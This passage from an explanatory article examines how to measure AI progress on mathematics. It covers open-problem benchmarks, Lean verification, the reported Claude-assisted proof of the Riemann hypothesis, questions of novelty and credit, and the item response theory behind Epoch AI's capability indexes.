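These successes also vary in size and certainty. A construction passes even if it beats the published record by only a tiny amount. A formula that matches 20 digits is very likely to be right, but it remains a conjecture until someone proves it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

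Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems uses the same approach, with 50 problems from working mathematicians and a separate program to check solutions to each. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* describes the collection as a way to supply "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions. Epoch also sorts the problems by how significant a solution would be, so that a minor result doesn't count the same as a major one.

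The benchmark's highest achievable score is unknown, because a checking program can confirm a correct object but can't show that none exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable in the required form, so a perfect mathematician might solve 30 to 45 of them. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

The restriction to checkable objects rules out most of mathematics. The party problem, for example, would not fit either benchmark, because its solution is a statement about every large number of colours. Formal proofs cover much more of mathematics, which is the main reason Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean.

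An earlier trial shows that even a formal list needs careful selection. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI proof-search system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in a public Lean collection. It solved nine statements (2.5%), which came from seven problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system had clearly resolved only four of the seven. Two others are still open because the system solved only some of the parts or a variant of the question. Whether the last is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

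The similar rates in these trials are partly a coincidence. Tsoukalas and colleagues used whatever problems volunteers had translated into Lean, Bloom picked important problems that had resisted earlier attempts, and HorizonMath used problems whose answers a program could check. The systems and budgets also differed. There is no reason to expect that Tsoukalas's system would solve 3% of Bloom's 68 problems.

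### Why the number of solved problems is a poor growth curve

The number of results OpenAI announces is an unreliable measure of its models' ability. The company announced one major result in May, ten in August, more than 100 in September and 372 in October. Between the first and last of these announcements, the number doubled every 16 days on average. But on 26 October OpenAI announced only three new results, and nobody attributed the drop to a decline in its models' ability.

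The size of each announcement depends on how many problems a company attempts and when it decides to publish. If a model solves 9% of the problems it is given, a company will announce about nine solutions if it poses 100 problems and about 360 if it poses 4,000. In September, before any of the solutions were public, OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Some of these are probably among the results it published in October, so adding the two figures would probably count some problems twice.

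Successive results on the same problem also inflate the count. The October release included a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced a proof for every dimension. A simple tally counts both results, even though the second covers the four-dimensional case.

The number of new solutions can also fall while models improve, because the easiest problems are usually solved first. Suppose a list has 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and the first capable model solves 80 of the easy ones. A better model can solve 95 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, but 80 of these are already solved, so it adds only 25 new solutions.

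Many mathematicians think AI's ability has undergone a "phase transition", according to Quanta Magazine. They base this mainly on which problems AI has solved, and their judgment would be reasonable even if AI had solved only a handful. A count of solved problems gives the unit-distance conjecture the same weight as a forgotten question that a graduate student could have answered in a week.

A list of problems fixed in advance gives a better measure of speed. All 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős were open in August. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them (25%), according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, which credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release. Astra had solved five of the 17 in Epoch AI's own runs. If the other 12 all came from the October release, OpenAI's newer model solved at least 19% of the 63 problems Astra had left unsolved, much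 more than its 9% on the pool as a whole.

This is the best evidence of rapid progress on open problems, because OpenAI had no say in choosing them. But the 17 solutions include any by people working without AI, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts its model made or how much each one cost. Astra's two solutions under the $300 limit therefore can't be compared with the 17 found by any means to measure how fast AI is improving.

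The list will be harder to use for testing future models. Once their training data includes the published solutions, a fair test will have to leave out those 17 problems and use only the other 51. Neither Astra nor OpenAI's newer model solved any of these, so a later model could be considerably better and still score lower.

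## How is an AI proof shown to be correct, new and the machine's own?

To count a problem as solved by AI, someone has to decide that the proof is correct, that nobody had already solved the problem and that the AI did the work. A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anthropic has generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October over a sign error made apparently new claims, but their proofs didn't work.

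### What Lean checks and what it can't

Lean checks a proof in two stages, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A large program called the elaborator translates the proof, whether written by a person or an AI, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each step of the translation follows by a fixed rule from Lean's axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. For example, if the kernel has accepted that every prime number above 2 is odd and that p is a prime number above 2, it will accept that p is odd. It will reject that step if the file never establishes that p is above 2, even if the step seems obvious to the author.

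A reader therefore has to trust the kernel but not the AI that wrote the proof. The kernel has had bugs, and in August 2026 Lean's developers published a post-mortem of one that threatened its reliability. As a safeguard, programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

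A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena blog, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean would accept a very short, valid disproof of it. Someone who read only the file's label could wrongly announce that a computer had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

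A Lean expert would spot that mistake at once. Other statements are much harder to check because they need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

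He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But the argument works only because mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. When a model proves a formal version of an open problem, its success might equally mean that a mistake in the formal version made the problem easier.

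Lean code can also be sound but prove something other than the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, though Buzzard calls even that impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but readers could easily assume it did.

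### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He supplied 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines of code instead of a readable proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a statement endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the language.

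Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof just over a week earlier, and the certification answers each of them.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say the right thing? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
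| Does it prove that exact statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | No sign of one. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

The answer to the first question matters most, because checking a proof with kernels cannot fix a wrong statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described Mathlib's version of the hypothesis well over a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof.

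The evidence that the proof is correct is also unusually strong. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt the whole project on an isolated machine and got the same 61.5-billion-byte file. Lean lists the axioms a proof uses, and this proof uses only the three standard ones. If Claude had left a step unfinished or added an assumption, it would have appeared on that list. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero".

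#### The generalised hypothesis

The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. This function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and its zeros (the points where it equals zero) control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. One of them starts from 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, and its zeros control how evenly the odd primes divide into those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 (5, 13, 17) and those that leave 3 (3, 7, 11).

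Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks of this claim at the University of Waterloo. The code proves five theorems, and all five passed. Together they cover the original Riemann hypothesis and the version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the much wider classes of L-functions about which mathematicians have made the same conjecture. Alpöge wrote that he expected his method to reach some of those classes with more time.

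#### What people understand of it

Much of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein compiled it and ran six kernels on it, all of which accepted it. Some reports, including Mint and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, had also described a written draft of more than 250,000 pages. That figure seems to have been a joke, for which Alpöge later apologised, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

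Even the short version is computer code, and by early December nobody had published a complete, readable account in a journal. The most detailed guide in late November was a 265-page draft that Rubinstein wrote with help from three AI systems. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, but it doesn't prove any of them outright, so readers still depend on Lean for those proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet.

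Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish a proof he didn't fully understand. Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog. The post argues that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, which wasn't possible before, and that throwing this one away would have helped nobody.

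Lean can be more reliable than expert readers for deciding whether a theorem is true. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the densest possible. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure of it, according to Xataka. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which he finished in 2014. The Riemann hypothesis took one day to certify because the proof was already formalised. The certificate doesn't show why the hypothesis is true, though, and mathematicians usually want a proof to do that too.

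The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". They require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. If a journal published the proof tomorrow, the institute could award the prize in December 2028 at the earliest. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved after the announcement, but given these rules, that is almost no evidence about whether the proof is correct.

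#### Correctness and growth

Lean makes claims about speed slightly easier to test, since a result that a computer can certify in a day has a firm date, while peer review takes much longer. But the number of Lean-checked results would be a misleading measure of growth. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) credits recent advances in AI with making it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean. More Lean proofs could therefore appear each year because models had got better at writing Lean, even if they had got no better at finding proofs.

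### Has someone already solved the problem?

A problem is listed as open when the people who keep the list don't know of a solution. One may still exist in an old paper that uses different terminology, or as a special case of a theorem about something else. A model can find such a paper by searching the web, or reproduce an argument from its training data without any sign that it is doing so. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether it is new, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive withdrew a claim about Erdős problems after mistaking existing solutions for new ones.

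Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI's contributions to Erdős problems that separates autonomous progress from progress made by finding and extending earlier research. In January 2026, the list included eight problems with meaningful autonomous progress and six of the second kind, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*.

Many results combine new reasoning with existing work that the model found. The software engineer Neel Somani pasted an Erdős problem into ChatGPT that month and had a full solution fifteen minutes later. The model had found a 2013 online post in which the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies solved a similar problem. Its own proof differed from his in important ways and gave a more complete answer to a version of Erdős's question. Mathematicians also build on each other's work, so using the post doesn't disqualify the result, but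 a fair description has to mention Elkies.

Some "open" problems already have published solutions, as Google DeepMind found when it ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. Aletheia, which is built on Google's Gemini model, repeatedly writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), by Feng and colleagues, reports that they resolved the status of 13 problems. Eight already had solutions in the literature. The solutions to the other five seemed new, a success rate of 0.7%, or 1.9% if all 13 count. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and warned of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI.

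It's very unlikely that anyone had published a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis without other mathematicians noticing. Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, had shared an unfinished proof with some mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford publicised the draft of more than 900 pages hours after the announcement. The draft uses a completely different argument, and Persiflage doubts it will succeed, partly because of rumours that Masullo made similarly ambitious claims around 2017.

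It is much less clear how new the ideas in Claude's proof are. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, who settled a similar question in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on counting how many times a polynomial is zero at the same point. For example, (x − 1)² is zero twice at x = 1, and calculus detects this because the slope there is also zero. Whole numbers have no slope, so the method did not seem to carry over to them. Alpöge says the new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

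In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge's description of the proof suggests a new connection. Other mathematicians can't judge how original it is until they understand the proof.

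Uncertainty about novelty also affects any graph of AI's discoveries over time. A result has to be reclassified from "new" to "found" if someone finds an earlier solution, and finding one can take months or years. The latest results have had the least time to be checked in this way, so a graph will tend to overstate recent discoveries compared with older ones and make growth look faster than it is.

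### How much of the work did the machine do?

Solving an open problem involves at least four jobs: choosing the problem, steering the work towards a promising approach, finding the proof and writing it up. An AI can do one of these alone and still need help with the others.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Somani's Erdős problem | Aletheia's Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge | Somani | Researchers, who used Bloom's list |
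| Steering | Mostly Alpöge, then Claude | No steering reported | Aletheia |
| Finding the proof | Claude, building on ideas it developed with Alpöge | ChatGPT | Aletheia |
| Writing and checking | Alpöge and Claude, in Lean; readable account unfinished | ChatGPT wrote it; Somani checked it and used another AI tool to formalise it | Aletheia wrote the solutions; AI and human experts checked them |

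People chose the problems in all three cases, so these results, like FrontierMath scores, are no evidence that AI can choose problems well.

The table's first column depends on Alpöge's own account, which Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Then, he says, "Claude began to leave me in awe". For example, the proof studies a weighted count of the primes up to some number X, and Claude proposed using √X theta lifts in a row. For the primes up to a million, this means a chain of a thousand transformations. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

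He also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". This makes it hard to believe that he secretly supplied the crucial steps. But he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he announced the proof the week the company went public. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the Lean check, but the Lean files don't record who had which idea.

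Persiflage thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems, but can't tell how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so other mathematicians couldn't try the same thing. Persiflage first compared Alpöge's achievement to taking a book containing the proof off a library shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison gave Alpöge too little agency and admitted not knowing how to judge what he had done.

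*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al., 2026), another Google DeepMind paper on Aletheia, proposes a scale that rates the autonomy and significance of such results separately. A result can be mainly human work, a collaboration or essentially autonomous, and its significance can range from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. On this scale, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably be a collaboration and a landmark, while Somani's result would be close to autonomous but far less significant. Because the results differ in both autonomy and significance, placing them on a single line of progress from January to November would be misleading.

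The three grades of autonomy are coarse, however. A collaboration could mean that a mathematician supplied the main idea and the AI filled in the details, or the reverse, so AI's share of the work could grow a great deal without a change of grade.

Results can show that AI's own ability is growing only if people gave it the same amount of help each time. Otherwise the improvement could come from a better mathematician, or from the same one learning to use AI better. First Proof's June and October rounds controlled for this by allowing no human input. A similar test for the Riemann hypothesis would give Claude the problem without Alpöge's ideas. To avoid contamination, the test would have to use the version of Claude from before the announcement, without internet access.

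## Is the growth exponential on any meaningful scale?

The number of problems an AI has solved can double, because it starts from a true zero and each problem adds one. Mathematical ability has no obvious unit or zero, so whether it can grow exponentially depends on how we measure it.

Suppose a pond warms from 1°C to 2°C, then to 4°C and 8°C. The Celsius reading doubles each time. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, and none is double the one before. The doubling depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. On both scales, though, each rise is twice as large as the previous one.

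Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which equal differences between readings mean equal differences in temperature. An interval scale is enough to show acceleration, which means that gains are getting bigger. To show that something has doubled, we need a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Kelvin is a ratio scale, and on it the pond warmed by less than 3%. A claim that AI's ability doubles every so many months therefore needs a ratio scale of ability.

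A percentage score is a ratio scale for the number of problems solved, since 40% is twice as many as 20%. It isn't a ratio scale for ability, because a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability. Most people with a mathematics degree, for example, would probably score zero on FrontierMath's Tier 4. A percentage isn't an interval scale for ability either, because if some problems are much harder than the rest, the last ten points can take far more improvement than the first ten.

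### How item response theory works

Item response theory tries to recover an interval scale from right and wrong answers. It came from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The basic formula is:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates weaker students from stronger ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability.

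A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, the chance is 73% for a student one unit above the difficulty, 88% for a student two units above, and 27% for a student one unit below. If a is 2, a student one unit above already has an 88% chance.

The method can compare two people who took different tests, as long as somebody took both. Suppose Ann gets half the questions right on an easy test and Ben gets half right on a hard one. Cara takes both and scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If a is 1 for every question and each test's questions are equally difficult, Cara's ability is two units above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard one. The tests are therefore three units apart in difficulty, and Ben's ability is three units above Ann's. With real data, a computer looks for the values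 of θ, a and b that best fit everybody's answers at once.

Adding 100 to every ability θ and every difficulty b would not change the predictions, which depend only on the difference θ − b. The zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so it makes no sense to say that θ has doubled. At best θ is an interval scale, which would be enough to show acceleration.

### The same scores as a line and as an exponential

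The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. In the formula above, the odds equal e^(a(θ − b)), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is a(θ − b). If ability, θ, rises by the same amount every year, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the odds multiply by the same factor each year, so the odds grow exponentially.

Three of the best FrontierMath Tier 4 scores show how different the two pictures look.

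| Date | System | Score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41 | 3.71 |

On a graph of the log-odds, the points climb fairly evenly, by 2.86 and then 3.79. On a graph of the odds, the first two points are near the bottom and the third is far above them. Both graphs contain the same information, so someone can make progress look steady or explosive by choosing between them.

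We can't work out the growth rate from these three scores, because both the systems and the problems differed. Google's system coordinates several AI agents, while the others are single models, and Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems before Astra's test. Small changes in a score near 0% or 100% also change the log-odds a lot. The first score is a round figure, and o4-mini's recorded result of 3 out of 48 would give −2.71 instead of −2.94. OpenAI rounds Astra's score up to 98%, which would give 3.89 instead of 3.71. A perfect score, like the one GPT-6.1 Sol got later that month, has infinite log-odds.

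Using only the corrected set of 41 problems removes one of these difficulties. On that set, the log-odds rose by about 0.42 a month from GPT-5 Pro's release in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5's in June 2026, and by about 0.61 a month from then until GPT-6 Astra's release in September. The apparent acceleration depends on a single problem. If Astra had missed one more, the second figure would have been 0.35, and progress would seem to have slowed.

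### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A better test needs more models and a wider range of problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) built a combined mathematics index from models' results on individual questions from the hardest level of MATH, all four tiers of FrontierMath, a set of mock AIME papers and the contests on MathArena. It used item response theory to put all the models on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) set to 150.

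They then fitted eight curves to the scores. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Differs between reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a bend | Changes once at most |
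| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The exponential curve includes the constant a, so the scale doesn't need a true zero. The curve implies that each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous year's, which is meaningful on an interval scale, but it doesn't imply that ability itself doubles.

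A flexible curve can match past scores closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to the scores of earlier models and measured how far its forecasts were from the scores of later ones. The researchers then added the next data point and repeated the process. Their main measure was the average forecast error over the following six months.

The same study tested three other measures in this way: a general index of AI ability, time horizons (which use human working time), and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 in mathematics and on all the other measures except WeirdML V2. For the three measures that sped up, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times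 as fast as non-reasoning models.

But several other accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't pin down a precise growth rate. Different growth rates can give similar forecasts over short periods. For example, if the best model scores 160 and the index has been rising by 14 points a year, a straight line gives 174 after one year and 188 after two. If each year's gain is instead 50% larger than the last, the index reaches 181 and then about 212. But after six months the two forecasts are only about two points apart, less than the uncertainty in a typical leading model's score.

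The study's design also limits what it can show about the change that came with reasoning models. For mathematics, the first forecasts used data up to September 2024, the month OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so none of the forecasts tested whether a curve could predict the change in advance. The researchers also chose to separate reasoning models from other models in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to do better.

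The result also does not prove that reasoning was the cause. Epoch AI points out that companies began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months.

The single line did worse than the best curves. A straight line on this index means the odds of success grow exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If the index is right, the odds have grown faster than that since 2023. The doubling time may have dropped once, or it may have kept shrinking.

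### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A later update has data up to 1 September 2026, but it covers only the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not mathematics alone. The ECI combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the index and worked with Epoch AI on the paper. The index uses the same formula as the mathematics study and the same two fixed points, 130 and 150, but treats each benchmark as one large question scored from 0% to 100%.

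The size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Epoch AI could have set the two models that fix the scale 200 points apart instead of 20, and every yearly gain would then be ten times as large. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but that a change in the slope does indicate faster or slower progress. It also says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, which means that Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale.

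According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year. If the older trend had continued, the best score in early September 2026 would have been about 145. The newer trend gave 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't in the data used to fit the line, scored 166 in Epoch AI's September results.

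This is evidence of one change of pace, followed by roughly steady progress. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. But if we start from o1, released only three months after o1-mini, the first rate falls to 11.5, and progress seems to have sped up again after GPT-5. There are too few record-setting models to rule out a mild acceleration since 2024.

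The timing of the earlier change is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, estimated that the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The analysis assumed that the trend lines before and after the change met, so a sudden jump in September 2024 could have pushed the estimated date earlier. Unlike the April 2026 study, it didn't test a smooth exponential.

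#### Why there is no single doubling time

The odds of success do have a true zero, but getting a doubling time from them is difficult because benchmarks differ in discrimination, which Epoch AI calls slope. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test that mixes easy and hard questions covers a wider range of ability, but less precisely.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two equally difficult benchmarks. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. An AI needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

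If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the odds of success on a benchmark double every ln 2/(slope × 14) years, which is about 7.4 months for WeirdML and 2.8 months for ARC-AGI. Both figures describe the same growth in ability in the same models. Because the doubling time depends on the benchmark's slope, neither figure is the speed at which AI's ability doubles.

#### The mathematics version

Epoch AI also publishes a mathematics version of the index, the Math-ECI. It uses the same difficulty and slope for each benchmark as the general index, but Epoch AI estimates each model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. To get a score, a model needs results on at least two mathematics benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, compared with its general score of 166. It therefore does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

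The Math-ECI is useful for comparing models released around the same time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) used it to show that Anthropic's models were usually weaker at mathematics than their general scores suggested, though the gap might be narrowing. But the Math-ECI can't measure how fast mathematical ability has grown. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method makes scores in every field rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If AI had improved at mathematics twice as fast as at everything else, Math-ECI scores would not show it.

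The April study avoids this problem in its combined mathematics index by estimating question difficulty from mathematics results alone. It therefore gives more direct evidence of acceleration in mathematics than anything in the September update, but it covers no models released after April.

### Do these indexes measure ability?

All these results assume that equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability. There are several reasons to doubt this.

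#### The choice of curve

The equal steps on an item response theory scale come from the logistic function. Nothing in mathematics or psychology guarantees that this is the right curve, and another S-shaped curve can give different answers.

For example, suppose a model has many small chances to hit on an idea that solves a problem, and stronger models get more chances. If these ideas arrive at random, with an average of λ per problem, the model solves a share 1 − e^(−λ) of the problems. We could then measure ability by the logarithm of λ. Here are the scores on the 41 corrected Tier 4 problems under both assumptions.

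| Model | Solved | Ability with the logistic curve | Ability with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 8 | −1.42 | −1.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 36 | 1.97 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 40 | 3.69 | 1.31 |
| Monthly gain, GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5 | | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Monthly gain, Fable 5 to Astra | | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Progress speeds up by about 44% on the logistic curve but slows down by about 29% on the alternative. We can't tell from the three scores which curve is right.

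This case is extreme because it relies on a single test that the last model nearly saturated, and the curves differ most near 0% and 100%. To get an ECI score, a model must have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which should make the choice of curve less important. Only a very odd curve would turn the ECI's acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year into a slowdown, though a different curve could easily change the ratio between the two rates.

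The formula also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which can only be shifted or stretched. If each curve could have its own shape, we could infer the order of the models from the scores but not the distances between them.

#### Tests that suit the models

Researchers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, so the tests in the combined mathematics index changed at about the same time as the models. Early models' index scores depend heavily on MATH, while later models' scores depend mostly on newer tests such as FrontierMath.

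A mistake in linking the tests could create a false acceleration. Suppose a model's log-odds on a new benchmark rise by 2 in a year. If the benchmark's discrimination is 1, the model gained two units of ability, but if it is 2, the model gained only one. So if the method estimated discrimination for the newer tests at half its true value, steady progress would seem to double in speed, which is close to the acceleration that Epoch AI found. But the method estimates discrimination from the results of models that took both old and new tests, so the errors would have to be mostly in one direction to have this effect.

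The indexes also assume that a single number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges this assumption. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Adding more software benchmarks to the general index could therefore reverse their order. Similarly, if newer benchmarks concentrate on the kinds of problem that reasoning models are trained to solve, part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in what the benchmarks test.

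#### The timing of releases

We can only plot a model once a company has released it or published its results, and companies don't always do so immediately. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart, and the second scores ten points higher than the first. If it releases the first after nine months and the second after three, the public sees a ten-point gain in six months, so progress looks twice as fast as it was.

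Frequent releases can also mislead because a string of small improvements puts more points on a graph and gives that period more weight. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by preparing the data in four ways. In one, it included only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In another, it drew a line between successive records to get a value for every day. The main conclusions held in all four. This is good evidence that the number of releases didn't create the acceleration, but these methods can't correct for models that companies kept to themselves, because nobody outside those companies knows when they were finished.

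### What the indexes can still tell us

Most of these objections don't apply to the order of the models. A different curve would stretch some gaps and shrink others, but it would rarely put a weaker model ahead of a much stronger one. Different tests also mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

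These figures partly reflect how much AI has improved. Almost any test will rank a 2026 model above a 2023 one, so including models from several years raises the correlation between tests even if they disagree about models from the same year. Agreement on the order of models is also no evidence of how far apart their abilities are.

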